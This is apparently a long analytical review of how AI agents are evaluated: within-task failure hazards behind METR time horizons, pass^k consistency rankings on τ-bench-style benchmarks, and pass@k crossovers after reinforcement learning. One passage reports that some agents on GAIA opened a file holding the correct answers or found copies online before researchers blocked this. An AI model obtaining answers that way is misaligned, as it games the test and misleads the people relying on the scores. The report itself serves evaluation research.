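If every task had the same constant hazard, each doubling of task length would square the success rate, so 73% at half an hour would become 53% at one hour and 8% at four. The average in the table falls much more slowly because nearly all the successes on four-hour tasks come from the easier half. The 50% horizon is 91 minutes and the 80% horizon is 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. Hamilton's method would give a falling hazard, even though the hazard does not fall during any task.

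Demographers described this effect in the 1970s, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote to the original proposal. It may also partly explain the low κ for people, because METR's human curve combines participants of different abilities.

The invented agent's rank against another agent can also depend on the required success rate. Suppose a second agent has a half-life of 75 minutes on every task, which gives it an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. The first agent has the longer horizon at 50% (91 minutes against 75), but the second has the longer horizon at 80% (24 minutes against 20). The order changes even though both agents have constant hazards on every task. Ord's prediction that agents never change order therefore also requires that difficulty vary across tasks in the same way for every agent.

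*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that any logistic success curve with a slope β of 1 or less can be produced exactly by averaging success curves that each have a constant hazard. A slope above 1 rules this out, because it implies a hazard that rises at first, and averaging constant-hazard curves can only produce a hazard that falls or stays level.

Anyone can apply this test using a model's published 50% and 80% horizons. The 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon, so β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. By METR's figures, both Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max meet this condition, so neither curve is evidence of a falling hazard.

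The test depends on a good estimate of the slope. Zhao's fits to TH1.0 gave slopes above 1 for 15 of 32 models, including GPT-5 at 1.11, but METR's published horizons for GPT-5 imply a slope of 0.81.

Hazards that rise during a task can produce a flat curve as well. In Zhao's model, the chance of completing a task is

p = exp(−Z·(t/s)^k)

where k describes how the hazard changes within a task, as κ does in a Weibull curve, and Z is a multiplier for that task's difficulty. A logistic curve with slope β can come from any k equal to or greater than β, and from no smaller one. A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a slowly falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a steeply rising one (k = 2).

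Hamilton's κ is likewise only a lower limit on k. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varying difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, below Hamilton's range for leading AI models.

### What pairs of runs add

Repeated runs of the same task contain information that the curve lacks. If two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is p², and squaring Zhao's formula doubles the exponent:

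p² = exp(−2Z·(t/s)^k)

Making the task 2^(1/k) times longer lowers the success rate as much as requiring two successes does. The pass^2 curve is the ordinary success curve shifted towards shorter tasks by that factor, so the size of the shift gives k. With constant hazards, the chance of succeeding in two runs of a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding in one run of a two-hour task. In the table above, the chance of two successes at one hour is the average of 0.25² and 0.92², or 45%, which matches the single-run average at two hours.

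For an agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes, the horizon for two successes would be 42 minutes with k = 0.8, 50 minutes with k = 1, and 71 minutes with k = 2. A large k means each task has a fairly sharp limit, so runs of the same task tend to agree.

The θ values in the last section are estimates of 1/k. Their medians on TH1.1 correspond to a k of 1.5 across all the models and 1.9 for the ten strongest. Both values would mean that the hazard rises during a task.

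The estimate assumes that runs of a task are independent, that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length, and that the ordinary success curve is logistic. Faults shared by several runs would make hazards falsely appear to rise, while random errors in the human times would push the estimate the other way.

Across more than 600 combinations of model and analysis, none of the 95% intervals indicated a falling hazard. Evidence for a rising hazard was strongest among the five best models on TH1.0. Their intervals were all entirely on the rising side, even when Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches. On TH1.1, the same was true of three of the five leading models with enough such pairs. But when Zhao used every pair and kept only the TH1.1 tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely on the rising side, so the result depends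 heavily on tasks whose lengths are estimates.

The two models that swapped places in late 2025 show no consistent difference:

| Model | 1/k on TH1.0 (95% interval) | 1/k on TH1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.45 (0.21 to 0.80) | 0.36 (0.21 to 0.56) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.04 to 0.57) | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.85) |

A value below 1 means a rising hazard. Codex-Max's hazard appears to rise faster than Opus 4.5's on the first task set and slower on the second, but the intervals overlap widely on both. The flatness of Opus 4.5's published curve is not evidence that its hazard falls.

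Zhao's fits also differ from METR's at 50%, where they put Codex-Max ahead of Opus 4.5 by 195 minutes to 132 on the TH1.0 task set and by 336 to 294 on TH1.1. Zhao selects and weights the data somewhat differently from METR and wasn't trying to produce better horizon estimates, but the difference still makes Opus 4.5's lead at 50% look less secure than it does from METR's figures alone.

### The same steps in a longer task

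Reading k as a change in hazard during a task also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first half hour of a four-hour task is as easy for the agent as a half-hour task. This could easily be false, since a longer task may come with more files or longer instructions from the start. Success would then fall faster with task length, and the estimate of k would be too high, even if the agent's failure rate never rose as it worked.

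METR's results can't show how agents fail during a task, because METR records only whether a run succeeds at the end, and each task has only one length. As long as success falls with length, the same results could have come from tasks in which the early steps are equally easy at every length, and a more sophisticated estimate from the same data couldn't rule that out.

Zhao therefore tested the assumption on an artificial task in which a program can check every step. The model starts with a number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in another, and continues down the lists. Each 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem. Each of the four experiments used 100 new problems, with eight runs of each problem at each length. Zhao fixed the designs and main analyses beforehand in dated documents, though not in a public registry.

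The table shows how much more often the model got the shared steps right when those steps were the whole problem than when they were the first half of a longer one.

| Experiment | Model | Steps | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
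| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Breakdown of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right on the short problem, compared with 573 of 800 on the long one. The prefix assumption failed every time. Part of the large difference for gpt-oss-20b came from 69 long runs that gave no readable answer, but counting them all as correct would still leave a difference of at least 22.8 points.

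The third experiment separated the causes by giving Qwen3-8B the long lists but asking for only 24 values. The longer lists accounted for 11.5 points, more than the whole effect, and asking for more steps added only 1.3. An extra sentence in the instructions, which told the model to stop early, reduced the effect by 3.3 points. The long lists added only 144 tokens (word fragments) to the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the difference, and asking for more steps also had a clear effect.

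The hazard also rose during these runs. If an agent's average hazard never increases, its chance of getting 48 steps right is at least the square of its chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the average success rate over 48 steps was 49.5 percentage points below the average of the squared 24-step rates. The other experiments also had shortfalls, including one of 13.2 points for gpt-oss-20b. This comparison uses two points within the same runs, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption. It shows that the hazard rises on some problems, though not necessarily on most.

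End-of-task results exaggerated the rise in hazard. In the replication with recommended settings, k was 7.45 when estimated only from whether each run got every step right, and 4.20 when estimated from where errors occurred within runs. In the simplest case, the effect of hazard changing during a task and the effect of longer tasks being harder from the start add together. A k of 1.9 on METR's tasks could therefore combine a slightly falling hazard (0.9) with greater starting difficulty in longer tasks (1.0). It is unknown whether METR's longer tasks are harder at the start, and arithmetic on lists is a poor guide to software projects.

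### Errors observed step by step

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) looked directly at what happens within runs, testing nine models on artificial tasks of different lengths in 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant failure rate per step described the decline in performance better than a straight line or a sudden drop. Yet within long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard.

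That fall is weaker evidence than it appears. A hazard is calculated only from runs that have not yet failed, and Mittal doesn't say that the calculation leaves out steps after a run's first error. The models rarely recovered from an error, so one early mistake could make many later steps wrong. If every step had the same 2% chance of an unrecoverable error, the share of correct steps would still fall from 89% in the first third of a 33-step run to 57% in the last third.

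Mittal's tool-use task gives a better indication. The agent follows a hidden chain of links, requesting each one separately. Qwen2.5-72B always reached the end of chains of two and four links, but succeeded 87% of the time with eight links and 13% with sixteen. A constant hazard would have given about 76% with sixteen. The rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per length, but so large a drop is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. Comparing chains of different lengths still relies on the prefix assumption.

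*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separated the effect of earlier errors from the effect of task length. The models kept a running total of numbers they looked up in a list, and the researchers edited the record of previous answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. With an error-free record, very large models stayed almost perfectly accurate for 100 turns, while smaller ones still got worse.

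For the very large models, the decline came mostly from having their own earlier mistakes in context. This would not raise the hazard on a task that fails at the first mistake, but it would make recovery harder on tasks that allow corrections. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Zhao still found rising hazards with reasoning models, so earlier mistakes are probably not the only cause.

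Agents on less artificial tasks often go wrong early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents to the original fault. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run. If every run had faced the same constant hazard, the median fault would enter that early only if about 98% of all runs failed.

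This might mean that hazards fall during such tasks, or that the sample includes many tasks the agents could never have completed. We can't tell which, because the sample includes only failed runs. The long delay between a fault and its visible effects also means that the measured timing of failures depends on which of the two is recorded.

### What the slope can rule out

A slope clearly above 1 would rule out hazards that are constant or falling throughout a task, if the prefix assumption held and the mix of difficulties were the same at every length. A slope of 1 or less, which METR's published horizons imply for Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max, is compatible with falling, constant and rising hazards. Two models with different slopes may even have the same hazard pattern within each task and differ only in how much their ability varies from task to task.

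If hazards fall during a task, an agent halfway through a long job is best left to finish it. If they rise, it may be better to divide the job, check the intermediate result and start a new run from there. In Zhao's third experiment, Qwen3-8B's error rate returned to that of a short problem when it was given the second half of a long problem as a new task, with the correct starting value. We can't tell from Opus 4.5's flat curve which approach would suit it better.

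Evaluators could test whether the slope shows how agents fail during a task by using tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps, and recording at fixed points whether each run is still correct. METR already repeats its runs, so most of the extra work would be designing these tasks. On open-ended software projects, it may be difficult to decide whether a half-finished attempt is still correct.

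## Agent benchmarks that rank models by success on every run

Several agent benchmarks run each model repeatedly on each task and rank models by pass^k, the share of tasks on which all k runs succeed. Raising k requires more successes on the same tasks, whereas raising METR's threshold from 50% to 80% compares models on shorter tasks. Two models can change places as k grows if one repeats its successes more consistently than the other.

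*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents. The agent follows a written policy to handle requests for a shop or an airline, while another language model plays the customer. A program then compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. GPT-4o, then among the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

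*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports a 61% success rate for GPT-4o on single retail runs. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, GPT-4o would have passed all eight runs on only 2% of tasks. Instead, it was dependable on a sizeable minority of tasks and inconsistent on many others.

### Models that change places as k grows

The clearest reversal between current models is on the leaderboard of CAR-bench, which tests assistants on ordinary requests, ambiguous requests and requests that may lead them to make things up. These are some of the organisers' baseline results:

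| Model | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^3 as a share of pass^1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 54% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47% | 31% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 37% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 leads on one run but falls behind both Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, GPT-5, when all three runs must succeed. Under the same requirement, GPT-4.1 overtakes Qwen3-32B. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, also uses the consistency measure in the last column.

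The one-point leads at k = 1 are almost certainly within sampling error. If the two models' results on the same tasks have a correlation of 0.5, it would take several thousand tasks for a one-point lead to reach twice its standard error, and about 400 for Opus 4.6's five-point lead at k = 3. The models are best treated as tied at k = 1, with Opus 4.6 probably ahead at k = 3.

Opus 4.6's lead at k = 3 also depends on the mix of tasks. It comes mainly from ordinary requests, where its pass^3 is 80%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2. On the tasks that test for made-up answers, GPT-5.2 leads 57% to 48%.

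*τ²-Bench* (2025) extended τ-bench with a telecom setting in which the customer can also take actions. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) then added 97 banking tasks that require the agent to search about 700 documents. GPT-5.2 had the best pass^1 on these tasks, 25.5%, when it searched the documents through a command line. It had the best pass^4, 13.4%, when it used a search tool that matches text by meaning, although its pass^1 with that tool was slightly lower, at 24.7%.

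With four runs per task, the two versions differ at k = 1 by three successful runs out of 388, and a pass^4 of 13.4% is 13 tasks. One or two different results could undo this reversal. Both versions use GPT-5.2, so a change of software alone can produce a small reversal.

*AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous instructions, using several scaffolds. When the goal was ambiguous, GLM-5.3 led a model labelled DS-Flash on pass@3, by 52.6% to 51.6%, but trailed it on pass^3, by 11.5% to 15.1%. The percentages match counts out of 192 combinations of task and scaffold, so the leads are two and seven combinations. Even if all 192 were independent, the lead of seven would be only about one standard error. Averaged over all six conditions, DS-Flash leads on pass@3 and GLM-5.3 leads on pass^3, which is further reason to doubt the reversal seen with ambiguous goals.

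A larger test showed wide differences in consistency but no clear reversal in the rankings. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that involve requests to simulated web services. All the models scored between 85% and 92% on pass@5, which requires only one success in five runs, but their scores on pass^5, which requires success on all five, ranged from 42% to 86%. If all 19 had the same true pass^5, chance would spread their scores over about seven percentage points, or somewhat more because many tasks share the same simulated world.

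GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 68.5% on a single run to 42.2% when all five runs had to succeed (pass^5), and GPT-5-mini's fell from 80.6% to 66.0%. The frontier models lost only two to four points. The two small models already had the lowest single-run rates, so requiring five successes widened the gaps but left them at the bottom. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest rate of at least one success in five runs (pass@5), 92.3%, but only average consistency, so it probably does not rank first on pass^5. Its single-run rate was 88.4% and the best pass^5 was 86.1%, so any change in first place would probably involve only a few points.

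### A reliability ranking based on task length

*Beyond pass@1* also reports that model rankings change, but its "reliability rank" uses single-run success on tasks that take people at least two hours, not pass^k. The paper compares this with each model's rank on tasks of up to five minutes. It therefore varies task difficulty, as METR does, and keeps the number of required successes at one.

The study used 396 tasks, divided equally among four lengths and three subjects: software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, completing 23,392 runs in total. With the standard scaffold, average success was 76% on the shortest tasks, 60% on tasks of five to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of up to two hours, and 52% on longer ones.

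The decline was mostly in software engineering, where a score that gives credit for partly finished work fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. The score fell from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research and only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some documents that take a person an hour to process take an agent only a few steps.

Khanal and colleagues emphasise GLM-4.5 Air's fall from first place on the shortest tasks to fourth on the longest:

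| Model | Up to 5 minutes (95% interval) | 2 hours or more (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% (±4.0) | 66.7% (±9.1) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% (±4.5) | 79.8% (±7.1) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% (±4.5) | 82.8% (±7.6) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% (±5.1) | 79.8% (±7.6) |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% (±8.6) | 34.3% (±9.1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% (±8.6) | 54.5% (±9.1) |

GLM-4.5 Air's one-point lead on short tasks is noise. The paper's other set of success rates puts it fourth on those tasks, at 91%, behind the same three models. That set probably averages all three runs, while the figures above are all multiples of 1/99, which suggests one result for each of the 99 tasks. On the longest tasks, GLM-4.5 Air trails each of the three models by more than twice the standard error of the gap. It goes from about level with them to clearly behind, so its success does fall more as tasks get longer, but this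 does not demonstrate a reversal in ranking.

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B are similarly level on short tasks, but Llama is 20 points ahead on the longest, and their intervals don't overlap. Khanal and colleagues describe Llama as rising to third or fourth place, but by the success rates they report, it ranks seventh on the shortest tasks and sixth on the longest.

Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small 3.2, a pair the paper doesn't single out, are the best candidate for a true reversal. In the second set of rates, Qwen3 32B leads by 84% to 73% on the shortest tasks but trails by 46% to 59% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. Each gap is nearly twice its standard error, but the evidence is weaker than it would be for a pair chosen in advance, because this one was picked from the 45 possible pairs among ten models.

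The subject of the tasks explains much of these differences. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, Mistral Small 3.2 completes 70% of the software tasks and Qwen3 32B completes 21%, but Qwen3 32B leads in web research, 65% to 46%. GLM-4.5 Air matches the other three leading models on long software and document tasks but completes only 50% of the long web-research tasks, compared with 79% to 81% for the others. A different mix of subjects could change the ranking at any task length.

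The paper also compares how much success varies among long tasks and among short ones. For the strongest models, the variance is about 2.5 times greater on long tasks, which Khanal and colleagues call a sign of capability. Most of this difference follows from the lower success rate on long tasks, because the variance of a pass-or-fail result with success rate p is p(1 − p). MiniMax M2.5's fall from 94% on the shorter half of the tasks to 83% on the longer half would by itself multiply the variance by 2.4, close to the paper's reported 2.6. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of whether a model repeats its results on the same task.

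### Whether consistency has kept pace with accuracy

At Princeton University, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from average success. Their twelve measures fall into four groups:

- Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time.
- Robustness covers its response to failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
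- Predictability covers how well its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Safety stays separate so that good average behaviour can't hide a rare disaster.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The measure closest to pass^k is outcome consistency:

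C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree and 0.36 if four of the five succeed. But an agent that fails every run also scores 1, so a high C doesn't mean that the agent is useful.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability.

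The two ranges are hard to compare, partly because an agent can raise its reliability score by failing consistently. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15, at 0.80. Robustness scores also have little room to improve, since 12 of the 15 agents already score above 0.9.

With five runs per task, the published figures are enough to estimate pass^2:

pass^2 = accuracy − (5/16)(1 − C)

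This gives about 10% for the least accurate agent and 75% for the most accurate, a gap of 65 points, compared with 63 points in accuracy. The more accurate agents are much more reliable if reliability means succeeding twice on the same task. The Princeton result is better understood as the narrower claim that agents have become more accurate without their results becoming much more repeatable on tasks they haven't mastered.

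The ranking by overall reliability differs from the ranking by accuracy. The most reliable agent has a reliability score of 0.87 and an accuracy of 74.6%, while the most accurate agent has a reliability score of 0.85 and an accuracy of 80.0%. The most accurate agent also ranks first on estimated pass^2, but two agents just below it swap places: one leads the other by 79.1% to 79.0% in accuracy but trails by 73% to 75% on pass^2. If the tracker weights the two benchmarks equally, the small number of airline tasks alone gives each of these figures a standard error of about four points, so the swap could easily be chance.

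An error in the February 2026 preprint's formula made agents look less consistent than they were. The formula overestimated the variation between runs and scored every task with mixed results as zero, even one with four successes in five runs. The final version corrects the formula and still finds that reliability has improved less than accuracy.

### Temperature, scaffolds and graders

A model's consistency depends partly on its temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in choosing each word. A lower temperature tends to make repeated runs more alike, which can raise pass^k and lower pass@k even if average success stays the same. Khanal and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, and Wan and colleagues used 1.0. The Princeton study used zero where it could, but users can't change the setting on reasoning models, so these ran at their providers' defaults. The study's comparisons of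 consistency between reasoning and non-reasoning models may therefore partly reflect differences in temperature.

Changing the scaffold can reorder models more than raising k does. In *Beyond pass@1*, Kimi K2.5 led GLM-4.5 Air 0.85 to 0.76 on the partial-credit score for tasks over 30 minutes with the standard scaffold. When the researchers added a notepad for the agent to record what it had learned, Kimi K2.5 fell to 0.71 and GLM-4.5 Air to 0.73. Published scores often come from different scaffolds, and Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, complains in its *τ-Bench leaderboard* announcement that developers rarely share their prompts, settings or computing budgets.

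A simulated customer adds variation that doesn't come from the model being tested. Shi and colleagues checked 194 conversations and found four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could prevent success. At that rate, even a perfect agent might pass all four runs on only 92% of tasks. The simulator probably affects all agents similarly, but its random mistakes matter more as k rises.

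Faulty answer keys have a different effect, because they are the same on every run. The Princeton group left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26, some of the faulty keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling. An agent that always follows the policy would fail such a task every time, while one that sometimes breaks it would sometimes pass. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy but did not reliably raise consistency. *MAD-OPD* (2026) notes that the latest release of τ²-bench contains more than 75 corrections to airline and retail tasks, so older scores may not be comparable with new ones.

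Leaked answers can also distort a ranking. Princeton's software for GAIA originally let agents open a file that contained the correct answers, and some agents found copies online. An agent that finds the answers on some runs but not others would look both more accurate and less consistent than it is. The researchers blocked access to both sources before publishing the final results.

When a grader gives partial scores, the ranking also depends on the score required to pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026) recalculated its pass^3 ranking with different pass marks. Moving the mark from 0.75 to 0.70 or 0.80 reversed the order of roughly one in 20 pairs of models, ignoring ties, and moving it to 0.90 reversed about one in eight.

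With three runs per task, a model that sometimes fails a task can easily pass all three. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the usual formula then gives a standard error of zero for that task, although the model could still fail the next run. More runs would correct this, but telling apart two models whose pass^3 differs by a few points also takes hundreds of tasks.

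## Base and reasoning-trained models, ranked on one attempt and on many

A model that fails most of its attempts can still rank well on pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts. This measure produces a well-known reversal in ranking between base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the reasoning models trained from them with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks its final answers, and the model's weights are adjusted to make successful responses more likely.

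*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up as the number of attempts grew, and usually overtook them. The maths tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Models had up to 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks, and up to 1,024 on the AIME and another competition.

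On Minerva, a set of maths and physics questions, the 32B base model's solve rate at k = 128 was about nine percentage points higher than the trained version's. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Results were similar on programming and visual tests.

In another experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common RLVR method, and tested it on 821 others:

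| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

At k = 256, the trained model was about seven problems behind the base model after 150 training steps and 43 behind after 450. The crossover was less clear in this experiment than Yue and colleagues suggest when they describe it as consistent across benchmarks. Models trained with three of the six algorithms they compared were slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256 on these problems, and all six were ahead on MATH500, an easier set.

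### How training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k

Suppose a base model solves task 1 in 50% of attempts and task 2 in 1%. Training raises its success rate to 90% on task 1 and lowers it to 0% on task 2.

| Attempts (k) | Base, task 1 | Base, task 2 | Base, average | Trained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 55% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 50% |
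| 256 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 50% |

On one attempt, the trained model scores 40 points higher than the base model on task 1 and only one point lower on task 2. The base model takes the lead at five attempts (k = 5). Within ten attempts, it almost always solves task 1 too, so the trained model's advantage there nearly disappears. Further attempts help only on task 2, which the trained model never solves.

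Training with GRPO can eliminate rare successes. GRPO compares several responses to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response fails, the scores are all the same, and the model learns almost nothing from that problem. Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that at a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no success. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same weights and makes the model favor its usual approach more strongly, so the rare correct solution can disappear before training reinforces it.

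Zhou's experimental evidence for this explanation is doubtful because the counts conflict. GRPO appears to lose an average of 654 problems among those the base model rarely solves, but only 201 among all problems, even though the second group includes the first.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that such a trade-off is unavoidable under certain conditions. In its mathematical model, the AI chooses among a fixed set of solution strategies, and training shifts probability among them. If each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If it is also true that only strategies with below-average overall success can solve the hardest problems, the pass@k curves must cross. But if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can shift towards it without any loss.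 The model assumes a fixed set of strategies, so the proof doesn't establish whether training creates new ones.

Some real problems diverge like the two invented tasks. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, describes two AIME problems that the same starting model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, it solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. On problems that trained models could no longer solve, they tended to repeat a single wrong answer. In half the cases, that answer was already the starting model's most common mistake.

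### Lucky guesses and flawed reasoning

The base models' lead at large k could come partly from guessing. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without any RLVR training, on probability problems with only 30 possible answers. The model got every problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among 30 answers would succeed within 256 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time.

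Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting G(τ), the share of tasks on which a model's success rate is at least τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of this share over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

Pass@1 gives every success-rate threshold the same weight. For pass@256, the weighted average threshold is 1/257, or about 0.4%, so it mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds. On probability problems unlike those used in training, the base model did well at thresholds below 1% but much worse at 2.5%.

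The trained models' ranking also depended on the required success rate. Averaged over five kinds of problem, a model trained with GRPO reached a 20% success rate on 22.7% of problems, compared with 20.3% for one trained with a related method, GSPO. The GSPO model ranked higher when the required rate was 80%, which it reached on 15.4% of problems, compared with 12.0% for the GRPO model.

Guessing doesn't explain all the base models' successes, though. Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one response with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programs are also very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

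*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts per problem on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. When only the answers counted, the base model caught up. On three other benchmarks, grading the reasoning showed little or no benefit from training.

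The grader was an 8-billion-parameter language model, which can make mistakes, so Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each response and checked some difficult cases by hand. Its grades could still be biased toward the style of a trained model, which a large-scale comparison with human graders would test.

### Longer training and different methods

ProRL's developers reported in 2025 that prolonged training on varied subjects extended the range of problems their 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve. Yang retested it and three other trained models on 1,060 competition problems, giving each model 128 attempts per problem. The table shows each trained model's lead over its starting model. The starting models had already learned from a stronger model's written solutions.

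| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points |

Yang accepts a crossover only if the trained model is significantly ahead of the base model at some number of attempts k and significantly behind at a larger one, after correcting for testing many values of k. The two 1.5B models meet this standard, but the two 7B models don't. The 1.5B models fall behind somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts.

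ProRL's training may have added something despite the model's deficit at k = 128, where it solved about 11 problems that the starting model hadn't but lost 33 that the starting model had solved. Some of these gains and losses could be chance, since a problem with a 1% success rate has a 28% chance of yielding no success in 128 attempts. But many of the losses are probably real, because in an earlier test, 13 of the 22 problems ProRL lost still had no success after 4,352 attempts.

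*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan et al., 2026) also found that, during training, a 7B Qwen model learned to solve some problems it had previously failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training set, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

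The same team then concentrated training on problems with few or no successes. This kept pass@256 at or above the base model's on all four benchmarks tested. On OlympiadBench, pass@1 rose from 28.5% to 37.1%, slightly less than the 39.6% reached with standard GRPO. Training can therefore raise pass@1 by a large amount without lowering pass@k at large k.

The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a model from the pretraining stage raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly raised pass@1. However, 32 attempts may be too few to reveal a crossover that appears with more attempts.

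### Where the dispute stands

The evidence for many published crossovers is weaker than it looks on their graphs. Yang re-evaluated nine public models, four of which Yue and colleagues had used, at standard limits on response length. All four fell behind their base models between k = 25 and k = 74, but only one of the nine met Yang's standard for confirming a crossover, and it no longer did after an adjustment for the number of models tested. The others may still have real crossovers. For ProRL under these limits, the test had only a 14% chance of confirming a crossover of the size Yang estimated.

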